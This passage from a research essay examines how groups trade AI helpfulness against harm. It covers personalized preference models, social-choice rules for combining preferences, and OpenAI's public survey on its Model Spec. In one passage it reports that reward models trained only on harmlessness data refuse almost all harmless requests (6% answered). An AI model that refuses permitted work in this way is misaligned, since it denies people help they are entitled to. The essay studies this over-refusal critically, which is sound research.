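|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with two planted groups | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM with nothing planted | 57% | 54% |
| Community Alignment | 67% | 67% |

The method can therefore find large, simple disagreements, even with as little data per person as PRISM provides.

The researchers also found an error in the public code for an earlier method of personalizing preference models. The code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred response by its punctuation. Correcting the format reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%. Some earlier evidence that personal weights work well may be similarly unreliable.

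### Why the personal part might add nothing

One explanation is that people mostly agree about which response is better. This fits the Community Alignment result, but differences between people can be real without improving predictions much. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found stable differences in how PRISM participants weighted several features of responses, especially length. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments also rewarded length less in their ratings, even in other conversations. But information about the person improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved them by 1.11 points.

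Prediction accuracy also misses many differences between people, because personal weights improve it only when they change which response the model expects someone to choose. Suppose groups A and B each make up half the population, and group A's exchange rate is four times group B's. When they compare assistants X and Y, the best single guess is that everybody picks X, which is right 51% of the time. Guessing Y for group A and X for group B is right 61% of the time, a gain of 10 points. But if only one comparison in 50 split the groups this way and they agreed on the rest, the overall gain would be 0.2 points, about the size of the random variation in the Community Alignment estimate.

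PRISM probably has too little data per person, since participants had a median of six conversations. The planted groups were easy to detect because they wanted exactly opposite things, whereas most real people dislike harm and differ only in how much. But more data from the same people may not help much. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* describes a follow-up study that recruited 530 PRISM participants again two years later and found that training on a person's own choices was only marginally better than training on everyone's. A lack of data is a weaker explanation in Community Alignment, where people made far more comparisons.

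The responses may also have been too similar. Zhang and colleagues showed that this is a problem in PRISM and designed Community Alignment to avoid it for broad values. For harm, it could still be a problem in both. The shared direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to Community Alignment had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with a direction for "safety," no more than a random direction might have. For Skywork's original scores, the similarity was 0.42. If few pairs differed in safety, fitting would have given it little weight. These cosine similarities are rough because an AI model wrote the example texts that define each direction. When a second model wrote examples for six of the concepts, the new directions matched the old ones only moderately, and the one for repetition reversed.

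Finally, the embeddings may leave out what people disagree about. Skywork's developers trained it to give each response one overall score, so it may discard distinctions that don't affect that score. In its embeddings, the directions for "safety" and "values" are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a person who cares only about safety would be hard to tell apart from one who cares about values more generally. The planted differences don't test this explanation, since the researchers defined them within the embeddings. Researchers could test it better by planting differences in the texts, for example by simulating people who count specific warnings that human readers have identified.

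*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict individual users' preferences, suggests that models still miss some personal differences. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, was right less than 76% of the time in every subject area, though newer models may do better.

For harm, the most serious problem is that the responses are too similar. If people compare responses that are about equally harmful, more comparisons or better embeddings would not show how they weigh harm. The null result is decent evidence that personal weights add little to predictions about everyday requests, but weak evidence about dangerous ones.

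### Corrections that don't change the exchange rate

Some methods do find differences between people, but only in how they use a rating scale or how strongly they react. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts a preference model's scores to each rater:

predicted rating = α × model's score + β

Here α measures how widely a person spreads their ratings, and β is their baseline. Raj estimates both from some of the person's ratings, then pulls the estimates toward the average. On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting a person's other ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. On the harm ratings in *PluriHarms*, it reduced the error by 9.7%. Most of the gain comes from the baselines, and that part appears even if the model's scores are shuffled. Age, politics, education and other recorded traits explained almost none of the differences between people. Only the link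 between gender and the baseline remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained about 2% of the variation in baselines.

The adjustment did not change which response the model predicted people would prefer, and the model was correct on 68.3% of pairs with or without it. If α is positive, the response with the higher score still gets the higher predicted rating. Multiplying the whole score by α also multiplies the weights on helpfulness and harm by the same amount, so every rater keeps the pooled model's exchange rate between the two.

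MixDPO has the same limitation because it lets only the strength of preferences vary. Imai and colleagues trained two small models with it and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their responses with those of a version that had not yet learned from comparisons. These are the win rates for the larger model, Pythia-2.8B, on 425 requests per data set:

| Training data | Fixed strength | Strength varies (lognormal) | Strength varies (gamma) |
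|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51% | 60% | 62% |
| Community Alignment | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 69% | 72% | 58% |

The method helped on PRISM and Community Alignment, but its results on Anthropic's data depended heavily on the choice of distribution. For the other model, Llama-3.2-1B, the gamma version reduced the win rate on that data from 72% to 55%.

Imai and colleagues also report that MixDPO better preserves the preferences of subgroups in PRISM, such as age groups. They measure how much more probable the trained model makes the response a person preferred. That number can rise for every group if the model just becomes more confident, so it doesn't show that the model represents disagreements between groups.

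The estimated variation in preference strength was larger in PRISM and Community Alignment than in Anthropic's data, and Imai and colleagues interpret this as a measure of how diverse the preferences are. But if 55% of people strongly prefer one response and 45% strongly prefer the other, their combined choices look like a weak preference that everyone shares. A method in which only strength varies can't distinguish the two cases.

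### What existing preference models reward

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open preference models directly by having them score every possible answer to questions from opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into shares with the logit formula and measured how close these came to the shares of people who chose each answer. On questions drawn from PRISM, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is perfect.

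The models differed much less in which groups they matched best. On US opinion surveys, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched people with more extreme politics relatively poorly. Instructing the models to answer as a particular group didn't remove these biases.

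The spread of the models' scores might explain this pattern better than their opinions do. If one model scores two answers 0.2 points apart, the formula gives shares of 55% and 45%. If another ranks them in the same order but scores them 4 points apart, the shares are 98% and 2%. The first model will match any group whose members are divided, while the second will match only groups that are nearly unanimous. People with extreme politics probably agree with one another more, so models with closely spaced scores would match them badly whichever answer scored highest. Comparing the order of answers would avoid this problem. Also, few of the questions concern what an AI system should do, so they can't measure how a model weighs helpfulness against harm.

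Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied that trade more directly. They trained 54 small preference models on Anthropic's data, using the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons or both. One of their tests contains dangerous requests, which a system should refuse, and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which it should answer. The models gave the appropriate response the higher score this often:

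| Training data | Requests to refuse | Requests to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 12% | 91% |
| Harmlessness | 99% | 6% |
| Both | 86% | 64% |

The models trained on only one kind of comparison mostly learned to reward either answering or refusing, whatever the request. The model trained on both kinds was more useful than either of them, but on each kind of request it did worse than the better of the two.

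The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. They selected the 10% of artificial neurons that were most active on helpfulness data in the helpfulness models, and did the same for harmlessness. About half of the selected neurons overlapped, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the models trained on both kinds of data lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the others changed accuracy by about one point or less. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the helpfulness models, it tended to push results on harmlessness tests in the opposite direction from activity copied from the harmlessness models. Helpfulness tests showed little sign of this conflict.

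The paper also reports "retention." Of the test items that at least one specialist gets right, this is the share that a model trained on both kinds of data also gets right. Retention averages about 0.6, which does not necessarily show a large loss. When one specialist nearly always favors answering and the other nearly always favors refusing, at least one of them is right about almost every item, so retention is nearly the same as accuracy. For the requests to refuse, retention was 0.86 and accuracy was 86%.

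These conflicts come from the two tasks that Anthropic set its workers, not from disagreements between groups of people. A preference model's balance between helpfulness and harm depends partly on how the developer mixes the data from the two tasks, so it could differ from that of every rater in the sample, even if the raters all agreed.

### Recovering a model's exchange rate

A direct test would give a preference model the same designed options that people have judged, work out its exchange rate, and see where that rate falls among the rates of each group. A study of medical decisions by AI systems shows how the first part can work. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four language models descriptions of patients and asked each one for the probability that the patient had a disease. Separately, they asked it to diagnose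 the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected costs are

- diagnosing the disease: (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: *p* × cost of a missed case
- deferring: cost of deferring

The researchers used a logit model to find the values of these costs that best explained the decisions. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, as in any choice experiment. If we ignore deferral, a system that starts diagnosing the disease once its probability exceeds 20% treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, because the expected harms of the two errors are equal at that threshold (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1).

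The cost ratios that the systems reported when asked predicted their decisions less well than the ratios recovered from their choices. For GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, the reported ratios predicted 24% of decisions and the recovered ratios predicted 82%. The other systems showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The recovered ratios have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to these decisions. Some systems deferred almost every time, which makes their ratios hard to estimate, just as people who always pick the safer option reveal little about their exchange rate.

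Preference models are easier to study in one respect, since they give scores instead of choices. Suppose one gives the following invented scores to three assistants from the survey about medicines and household chemicals:

| Full answers per 100 questions | People hurt per 10,000 questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 70 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 70 | 5 | 2.5 |

With five people hurt in both cases, 20 more answers add 1.0 to the score, or 0.05 per answer. With 70 answers in both cases, three more people hurt subtract 0.6, or 0.20 per person. The model's exchange rate is 0.20/0.05 = 4, so one more person hurt per 10,000 offsets 4 more full answers per 100 questions, or 400 full answers per injury. A real test would use many more descriptions and estimate both weights by regression. It would also reword each description several times, because a preference model might respond to phrasing or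 length.

This rate can then be compared with people's. Suppose the survey finds that the median exchange rate is 10 in group A and 2.5 in group B, and that rates in each group are lognormally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. A model with a rate of 4 would then have a lower rate than 82% of group A and a higher rate than 68% of group B. If the groups are equally large, the overall median is 5, so the model would be close to the middle of the population but too permissive for most of group A and too strict for most of group B.

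A single score can't fit both groups, so researchers should also train a separate preference model on each group's choices. If the groups' true median exchange rates were 10 and 2.5, and their models had rates of 7 and 4, the models would preserve about 40% of the gap on the log scale. Training on simulated choices with known rates of 10 and 2.5 would show whether the loss comes from the method or from the human data.

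The base model also needs checking. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used choices between polite and blunt remarks to estimate how language models weigh being informative against being kind. They trained two base models on two sets of feedback with two methods. The base model seemed to affect the final balance between the two values more than the feedback did, and most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. If preference models behave similarly, a mismatch with group A might come from the base model rather than from pooling A's choices with B's.

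Preference models normally score responses to a request, not tables describing an assistant, so the table format could affect the result. Researchers could also use actual full and partial answers, with a note in the request stating how many people each kind of answer would hurt. But the notes might also change the weights. When Yamin and colleagues told the systems the probability of disease, the systems deferred less and their implied cost ratios changed substantially. The result would be more convincing if both formats gave similar exchange rates.

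No published study seems to have done this test with harm. *Let Them Down Easy!* had people and preference models judge the same kinds of refusal, but the amount of harm at stake didn't vary. The audit of 23 AI models used the same scenarios as its human survey, but each scenario had fixed amounts of help and harm. It also tested finished systems instead of preference models. Scoring a few hundred descriptions with an open preference model would cost very little, and most of the expense would be the human survey.

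## What should be done when groups weigh harm differently?

Suppose a developer has measured how groups A and B weigh helpfulness against harm and must choose between assistants X and Y. X fully answers 90% of requests and contributes to 5 serious harms per 10,000 requests, while Y fully answers 70% and contributes to 2. Group A values X at 1.6 and Y at 2.0, and group B values X at 3.1 and Y at 2.6. These values show how much the groups disagree, but the developer still needs a rule for turning them into a decision.

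### The highest average

If the groups are equally large, X has an average utility of 2.35 and Y has 2.30, so a developer who maximizes average utility would choose X. Choosing X over Y lowers utility by 0.4 for each member of A and raises it by 0.5 for each member of B. Y would therefore have the higher average if A made up more than about 56% of the population.

This calculation assumes that an answered request is worth the same to everybody. The developer could just as well assume that avoiding a serious harm is worth the same to everybody. For members of A, X is then worse than Y by the equivalent of 1 serious harm per 10,000 requests, while for members of B it is better by the equivalent of 5. Y would now win only if A made up more than 83% of the population. Each person would make the same choices under either assumption, so the survey can't show which one is right.

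The assumption that everyone values help equally matters most when groups differ in how much they value it. The benefit claimants Dong and colleagues surveyed had a higher exchange rate than non-claimants, mainly because they cared less about speed. Assuming that both groups valued faster decisions equally would make claimants seem to care unusually strongly about wrongful rejections, although their measured weight on accuracy was slightly smaller than that of non-claimants.

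### The best deal for the worst-off group

Under a max-min rule, the developer chooses the policy whose lowest value to any group is highest. The lowest value is 1.6 for X and 2.0 for Y, both in group A, so the developer would choose Y.

Group size makes no difference under max-min. In the mixed population described earlier, a worried quarter valued X at −4.4 and Y at −0.4, and everyone else valued X at 3.6 and Y at 2.8. Max-min favors Y, and would still favor it if only 1% of the population were worried, even though X would then be better on average by about 0.75. This protects small groups with a serious complaint, but it also lets a small group with an unreasonable complaint control everyone's assistant.

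Max-min also needs a common zero point. The values above assign zero, for both groups, to an assistant that answers nothing and harms nobody. If the developer instead measures each group's loss relative to its favorite assistant, A loses 0.4 under X and B loses 0.5 under Y, so minimizing the largest loss now means choosing X. Noise in people's choices can also distort the result. Group C has the same exchange rate as A, but its noisier choices halve its estimated weights, so its estimated values are 0.8 for X and 1.0 for Y. Max-min would treat C as the worst-off group even if its members were just as satisfied as A's.

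Chakraborty and colleagues applied the rule to RLHF in 2024 with MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a mixture of preferences from the comparisons instead of a single preference model. In 2026, Brodkey and colleagues introduced a version of Nash learning that limits how much utility each group can lose. It served the worst-off group better in their coffee experiment. With either method, finding out which group is worst off still requires a common scale.

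### Ruling out policies that nobody should want

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better for one group without being worse for another. If X and Y are the only options, both are Pareto-optimal, because A prefers Y and B prefers X. Suppose engineers build an assistant Z that answers 82 of every 100 requests and contributes to 3 serious harms per 10,000. Group A values Z at 2.08 and group B values it at 2.98. Both groups prefer Z to Y, so the developer can drop Y without comparing one group's utility with the other's. The developer still has to choose between X and Z, because A prefers Z and B prefers X.

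An early attempt to train AI systems this way came from Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. Their method, POPL, looks for a set of reward models that suits different groups, without knowing who belongs to which group:

1. Generate many candidate reward models at random.
2. Put the human comparisons in random order. Keep only the candidates that rank the first pair correctly, then the survivors that rank the second pair correctly, and so on. If no survivor gets a pair right, skip it.
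3. When one candidate remains or the comparisons run out, save a survivor. Repeat with new random orders until there is a full set.
4. Change the saved models slightly at random and start again from step 2.

If a cautious rater and a permissive rater contradict each other, whichever comparison comes first prevails in that round, so different rounds preserve different views. In a robotics simulation, one group wanted an arm to move safely and another wanted it to move fast. POPL found policies that served each group well and some that were good compromises.

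The researchers prove that the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal with respect to everyone's comparisons, but only if no rater makes mistakes. With real raters, a mistake can look like another preference worth preserving.

They also tested POPL on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. POPL scored the harmful response to a jailbreak higher 17.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a standard preference model, but its accuracy on helpfulness was lower, at 66.1% compared with 68.2%. Ranking responses by the 10th percentile of the scores in POPL's set, a cautious rule similar to max-min, reduced the jailbreak rate to 15.0% and helpfulness accuracy to 65.7%. The fixed-score method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, used with its 1st percentile, had already reached 13.4% and 66.2%. It beats both versions of POPL by the Pareto standard, although the difference in helpfulness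 is tiny.

### A menu, or a setting above a safety floor

A developer could offer both X and Y. If A uses Y and B uses X, the average value rises to 2.55, higher than with either assistant alone. People should choose their own assistant rather than be assigned the one that suits their group's average, because most of the variation in harm weights is probably within groups. The menu can be short, since adding one model that deferred more to users achieved much of the possible benefit in the data from Mitic and colleagues.

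Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate systems for different groups to diners splitting up and going to two restaurants. Developers could form the groups in advance, for example by building one system per country, or collect everyone's feedback and then look for clusters. Separate systems could divide people unnecessarily or come into conflict with one another. Some institutions, such as a government that serves all its citizens, need a single system.

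A continuous setting would give people more control than a menu, and the developer could limit its range. Suppose no setting may cause more than 4 serious harms per 10,000 requests, and users can choose any mixture of X and Y within that limit. Group A would stay with Y. Group B would choose the mixture at the limit, with about 83 full answers and 4 harms, which is worth 2.93 to each member instead of the 3.1 they get from X. Anyone who proposes the limit should be able to say what benefit it brings in return for that loss of 0.17 per member.

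OpenAI already combines firm limits with adjustable defaults. Its October 2026 Model Spec lets developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model within both, according to Newsroom America. An earlier edition gives the example of a short, balding professor who asks to be roasted (OpenAI, 2025). The model can do so because users can switch off the default against insults, but nobody can switch off the rule against hateful content about protected groups.

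### When the harm falls on someone else

The case for menus and personal settings is strongest when users bear the harm themselves. Someone who accepts a higher risk of bad advice in return for fuller answers is much like a patient who accepts a risky treatment. Menus and personal settings work less well when the harm falls on other people.

Suppose the harms from X and Y affect people at random, regardless of which assistant those people use. Suppose also that the groups are equally large, use AI equally often, and weigh harm to others as heavily as harm to themselves. If each group uses its preferred assistant, everyone faces an average of 3.5 harms per 10,000 requests.

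| Policy | Value to A | Value to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses X | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.35 |
| Everyone uses Y | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.30 |
| Each group chooses, harm falls on the user | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.55 |
| Each group chooses, harm falls on anyone | 1.4 | 3.25 | 2.33 |

When harm can fall on anyone, the menu leaves group A worse off than any single policy would. Its members give up 20 answers per 100 requests and still face much of the danger from B's assistant. A self-interested member would switch to X to gain those answers, since the switch would hardly change the overall risk. If everyone in A did this, they would all end up with 1.6 instead of the 2.0 they would get if everyone used Y. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that AI systems that harm outsiders can create this kind of prisoner's dilemma. They argue that an assistant should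 promote its user's interests only within limits that protect other people.

An assistant also can't always tell who will bear the harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. He would be the only target, and he has asked to be persuaded. The model should still give only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate and copy the tailored arguments.

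Even when only the user is at risk, a personal setting may not reflect what is good for them, for example if they are a child or in a crisis. Tan and colleagues add that preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, so a person may come to want whatever an assistant has made habitual. These concerns justify protecting particular users, but not denying the setting to every adult.

### Citizens, the people at risk, or experts?

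If bystanders bear the harm, users' weights alone aren't enough to set the policy. One alternative is to use the weights of all citizens, since anyone might be a victim. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting representative citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect or appoint others to give feedback for them. Small children would need someone to speak for them. Conitzer and colleagues expect broad input to make a system fairer, more widely accepted, and less likely to miss something important.

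But most citizens may face little of the risk. Tan and colleagues point out that if most raters don't notice some forms of discrimination, a system trained on the majority's judgments will almost certainly cause harm. A nationally representative survey wouldn't correct this, because most of its respondents would miss the same discrimination.

Another approach gives extra influence to the people most exposed to harm. They have the most to lose and often know more about what the harm is like. The evidence from benefit claimants supports asking exposed people directly, since outsiders misjudged what claimants would accept. If A were the more exposed group and the developer counted each of its members twice, Y would beat X by 2.2 to 2.1. Tan and colleagues also consider a veto. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could reasonably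 refuse.

A veto is easier to defend for a definite right, like copyright, than for a small increase in risk. Almost any useful answer slightly endangers somebody, so giving everyone at risk a veto could block nearly all of them. The people at risk may also need the help most. The PRISM participant who credited a book about suicide methods with reducing their suicidal thoughts would probably have objected if other at-risk people had vetoed such information. Giving exposed people double weight avoids blocking everything, but the developer must still decide who counts as exposed and why the weight should be two instead of three. Conitzer and colleagues note that unequal weights break the democratic principle of anonymity, under which swapping two people's votes doesn't change the result. They leave open whether that principle should apply to AI.

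Experts and lawmakers can set limits where ordinary judgment is unreliable. A toxicologist knows better than most people how many injuries a full answer might cause, and few survey respondents can picture a harm that appears only when millions of people use a system. Experts are therefore valuable for estimating the amounts of harm and benefit in a choice experiment, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much benefit justifies a given harm. In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, AI experts saw less risk than the public did and also gave risk less weight relative to benefit. Greater knowledge could explain only why they saw less risk.

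Legal limits bind every developer, including those that would rather not consult anyone. Users can't avoid these limits by switching to a more permissive product unless that product breaks the law. But laws differ between countries and can restrict information that people have a right to. OpenAI's 2025 Spec tries to reduce that danger. If a local law requires the model to omit something the Spec would allow, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

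It would be reasonable to have experts estimate the harm and let users decide how to weigh it when they would bear nearly all of it. For harm to others, the weights would come from citizens, with extra attention to the people most exposed. Legal limits would cover harms too severe to leave to any of these groups. Many cases would still be hard to classify because advice to one person can harm another, as when bad advice to a parent hurts a child.

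### Choosing the voting rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose a method for combining people's preferences, since training one model on many people's feedback already combines them. The choice of method can decide the outcome. In their example, 23 people rank three options. The Borda count, instant runoff (which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places), and a method based on majority votes between pairs each pick a different option.

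No rule for combining people's preferences avoids every problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if a rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair using only people's opinions of that pair, then one person's preferences must decide the ranking regardless of everyone else's. In practice, developers have to let opinions about other options affect how each pair is ranked to some extent.

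The Borda count, which ordinary RLHF implicitly uses, suits chatbots badly because adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer wins, and near-copies are common among AI responses to the same request. Suppose 55% of people prefer a full answer to a partial one, and the developer adds a second partial answer that is almost the same as the first but slightly worse. If options get two points for first place and one for second, the full answer gets 110 points per 100 people. The original partial answer gets 55 points from the people who rank it second and 90 from those who rank it first, so it now wins with 145, although nobody has changed their mind.

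Some rules are also harder to manipulate. Suppose three people rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own. If the final score is the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4 by giving a 0, but if it is the median, it stays at 6. A developer could ask citizens how many serious harms per 10,000 requests they would accept and use the median answer. However, a median ignores how strongly people feel.

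Conitzer and colleagues propose two ways to build an explicit rule into training. In one, a jury ranks each set of responses, and the developer merges the rankings with a voting rule before training the preference model. In the other, a model predicts how each kind of person would rate a response, and the developer combines the predictions for a simulated population that matches the real one. The second would make it easy to compare average utility with max-min. But the developer would need to know which kinds of people differ, and recorded traits such as age and politics have predicted judgments of harm poorly. Classes of people found in a choice experiment might work better.

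They also suggest treating ethical principles as the voters. An AI system would learn to score responses on each principle separately, then learn how to combine the scores. Measured weights would fit this design. One model could score helpfulness and another harm, and the exchange rate between the two scores would be a number that anyone could inspect and dispute.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

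Tan and colleagues object to training AI to satisfy people's combined preferences. People may be unable to put some values on a single scale, and their preferences come from reasons and values that a utility score leaves out. Adding up weights also counts preferences without checking whether they deserve to count. If group B's tolerance for harm came from indifference to a minority, an average would still include it in full.

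They also argue that developers misdescribe their data. A worker who marks one response as less harmful is judging it against a standard and may personally prefer the other one, so averaging such judgments doesn't measure people's welfare. On this view, RLHF at its best teaches a system the standards that suit its role, much as people expect a good assistant to respect a client's wishes without helping the client hurt others.

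They instead favor having the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate standards for it that none of them could reasonably reject. Agreeing on rules may be easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's utility. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early practical attempt at public rule-making. The project used an online deliberation platform to gather people's views, turned those views into a written "constitution" for a language model, and trained the model to follow it.

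Negotiation can fail, and powerful parties can dominate it. Tan and colleagues reply that developers can use rules people would hypothetically agree to, and that separate systems are acceptable where outsiders face little harm. Using such rules requires working out what people would agree to, and measured weights are some of the best evidence available. They show who would object to a rule, how strongly, and what improvement in helpfulness might persuade them to accept it. A choice experiment can also identify people who refuse any trade-off, as we would expect from someone who considers two values incomparable.

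Tan and colleagues accept this use. They treat preferences as information about what people value and object only to making them the final target. Medical regulators already work this way. The FDA can consider how patients weigh risks and benefits without having to approve whatever those weights favor. Similarly, a developer could refuse to count a weight that reflects prejudice, as long as it explains why.

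### OpenAI asks the public about its Model Spec

The survey in *Collective alignment* (2025) shows how public preferences can influence a written rule, in this case OpenAI's Model Spec, and where a company may stop following them. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. All could read English, but they could write in their own language. Without reading the Spec, each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on contentious subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI generated three of the responses to cover a range of opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

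The AI model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The overall figure reveals little about how groups differed, since every group could have agreed 80% of the time, or one 95% and another 65%. It also depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation.

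OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Spec in two ways. An AI model searched for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer to people's. A researcher also read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed, for example, that people wanted the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy and practical constraints. OpenAI says that the higher a rule stands in the Spec's hierarchy, the less likely it is to adopt a change to that rule from public input, so participants had the least influence over the firmest limits.

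| Subject | What many participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Clearer permission | Clarified that it is allowed whatever the topic, candidate or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people | More of it | Declined, because of the risk of manipulation on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission | Postponed, pending more research and product work |

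OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both describe these three decisions. The October 2025 Spec contains the new wording on political content and still forbids tailored persuasion and restricts erotica. According to OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions*, the company's usage rules also ban individualized campaign messages, even if a person checks them before they go out.

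The only change that both summaries list as adopted clarified an existing permission, while the two requests that would have loosened a restriction failed, at least for now. There is a good argument for refusing tailored persuasion. Participants judged single responses, and a person who likes a political letter tailored to sway a voter is not the voter it manipulates. OpenAI concedes that participants ranked responses without weighing such trade-offs, for example between access to erotica and the safety of children. But the survey never showed participants the harm, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted it. OpenAI's staff weighed the harm themselves and never took the final proposals back to the participants.

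The exercise also focused on preferences that people shared and left disagreements for later research. OpenAI has since released CoVal, a data set in which participants write what they want a response to do or avoid. The data set is meant to show which values, including caution and helpfulness, lie behind a disagreement. To find out how much helpfulness people would give up for caution, or the reverse, OpenAI would have to vary both. For instance, it could describe a policy on tailored political messages, tell people how many honest campaigners the policy would help and how many voters it would expose to manipulation, and then change the two numbers.
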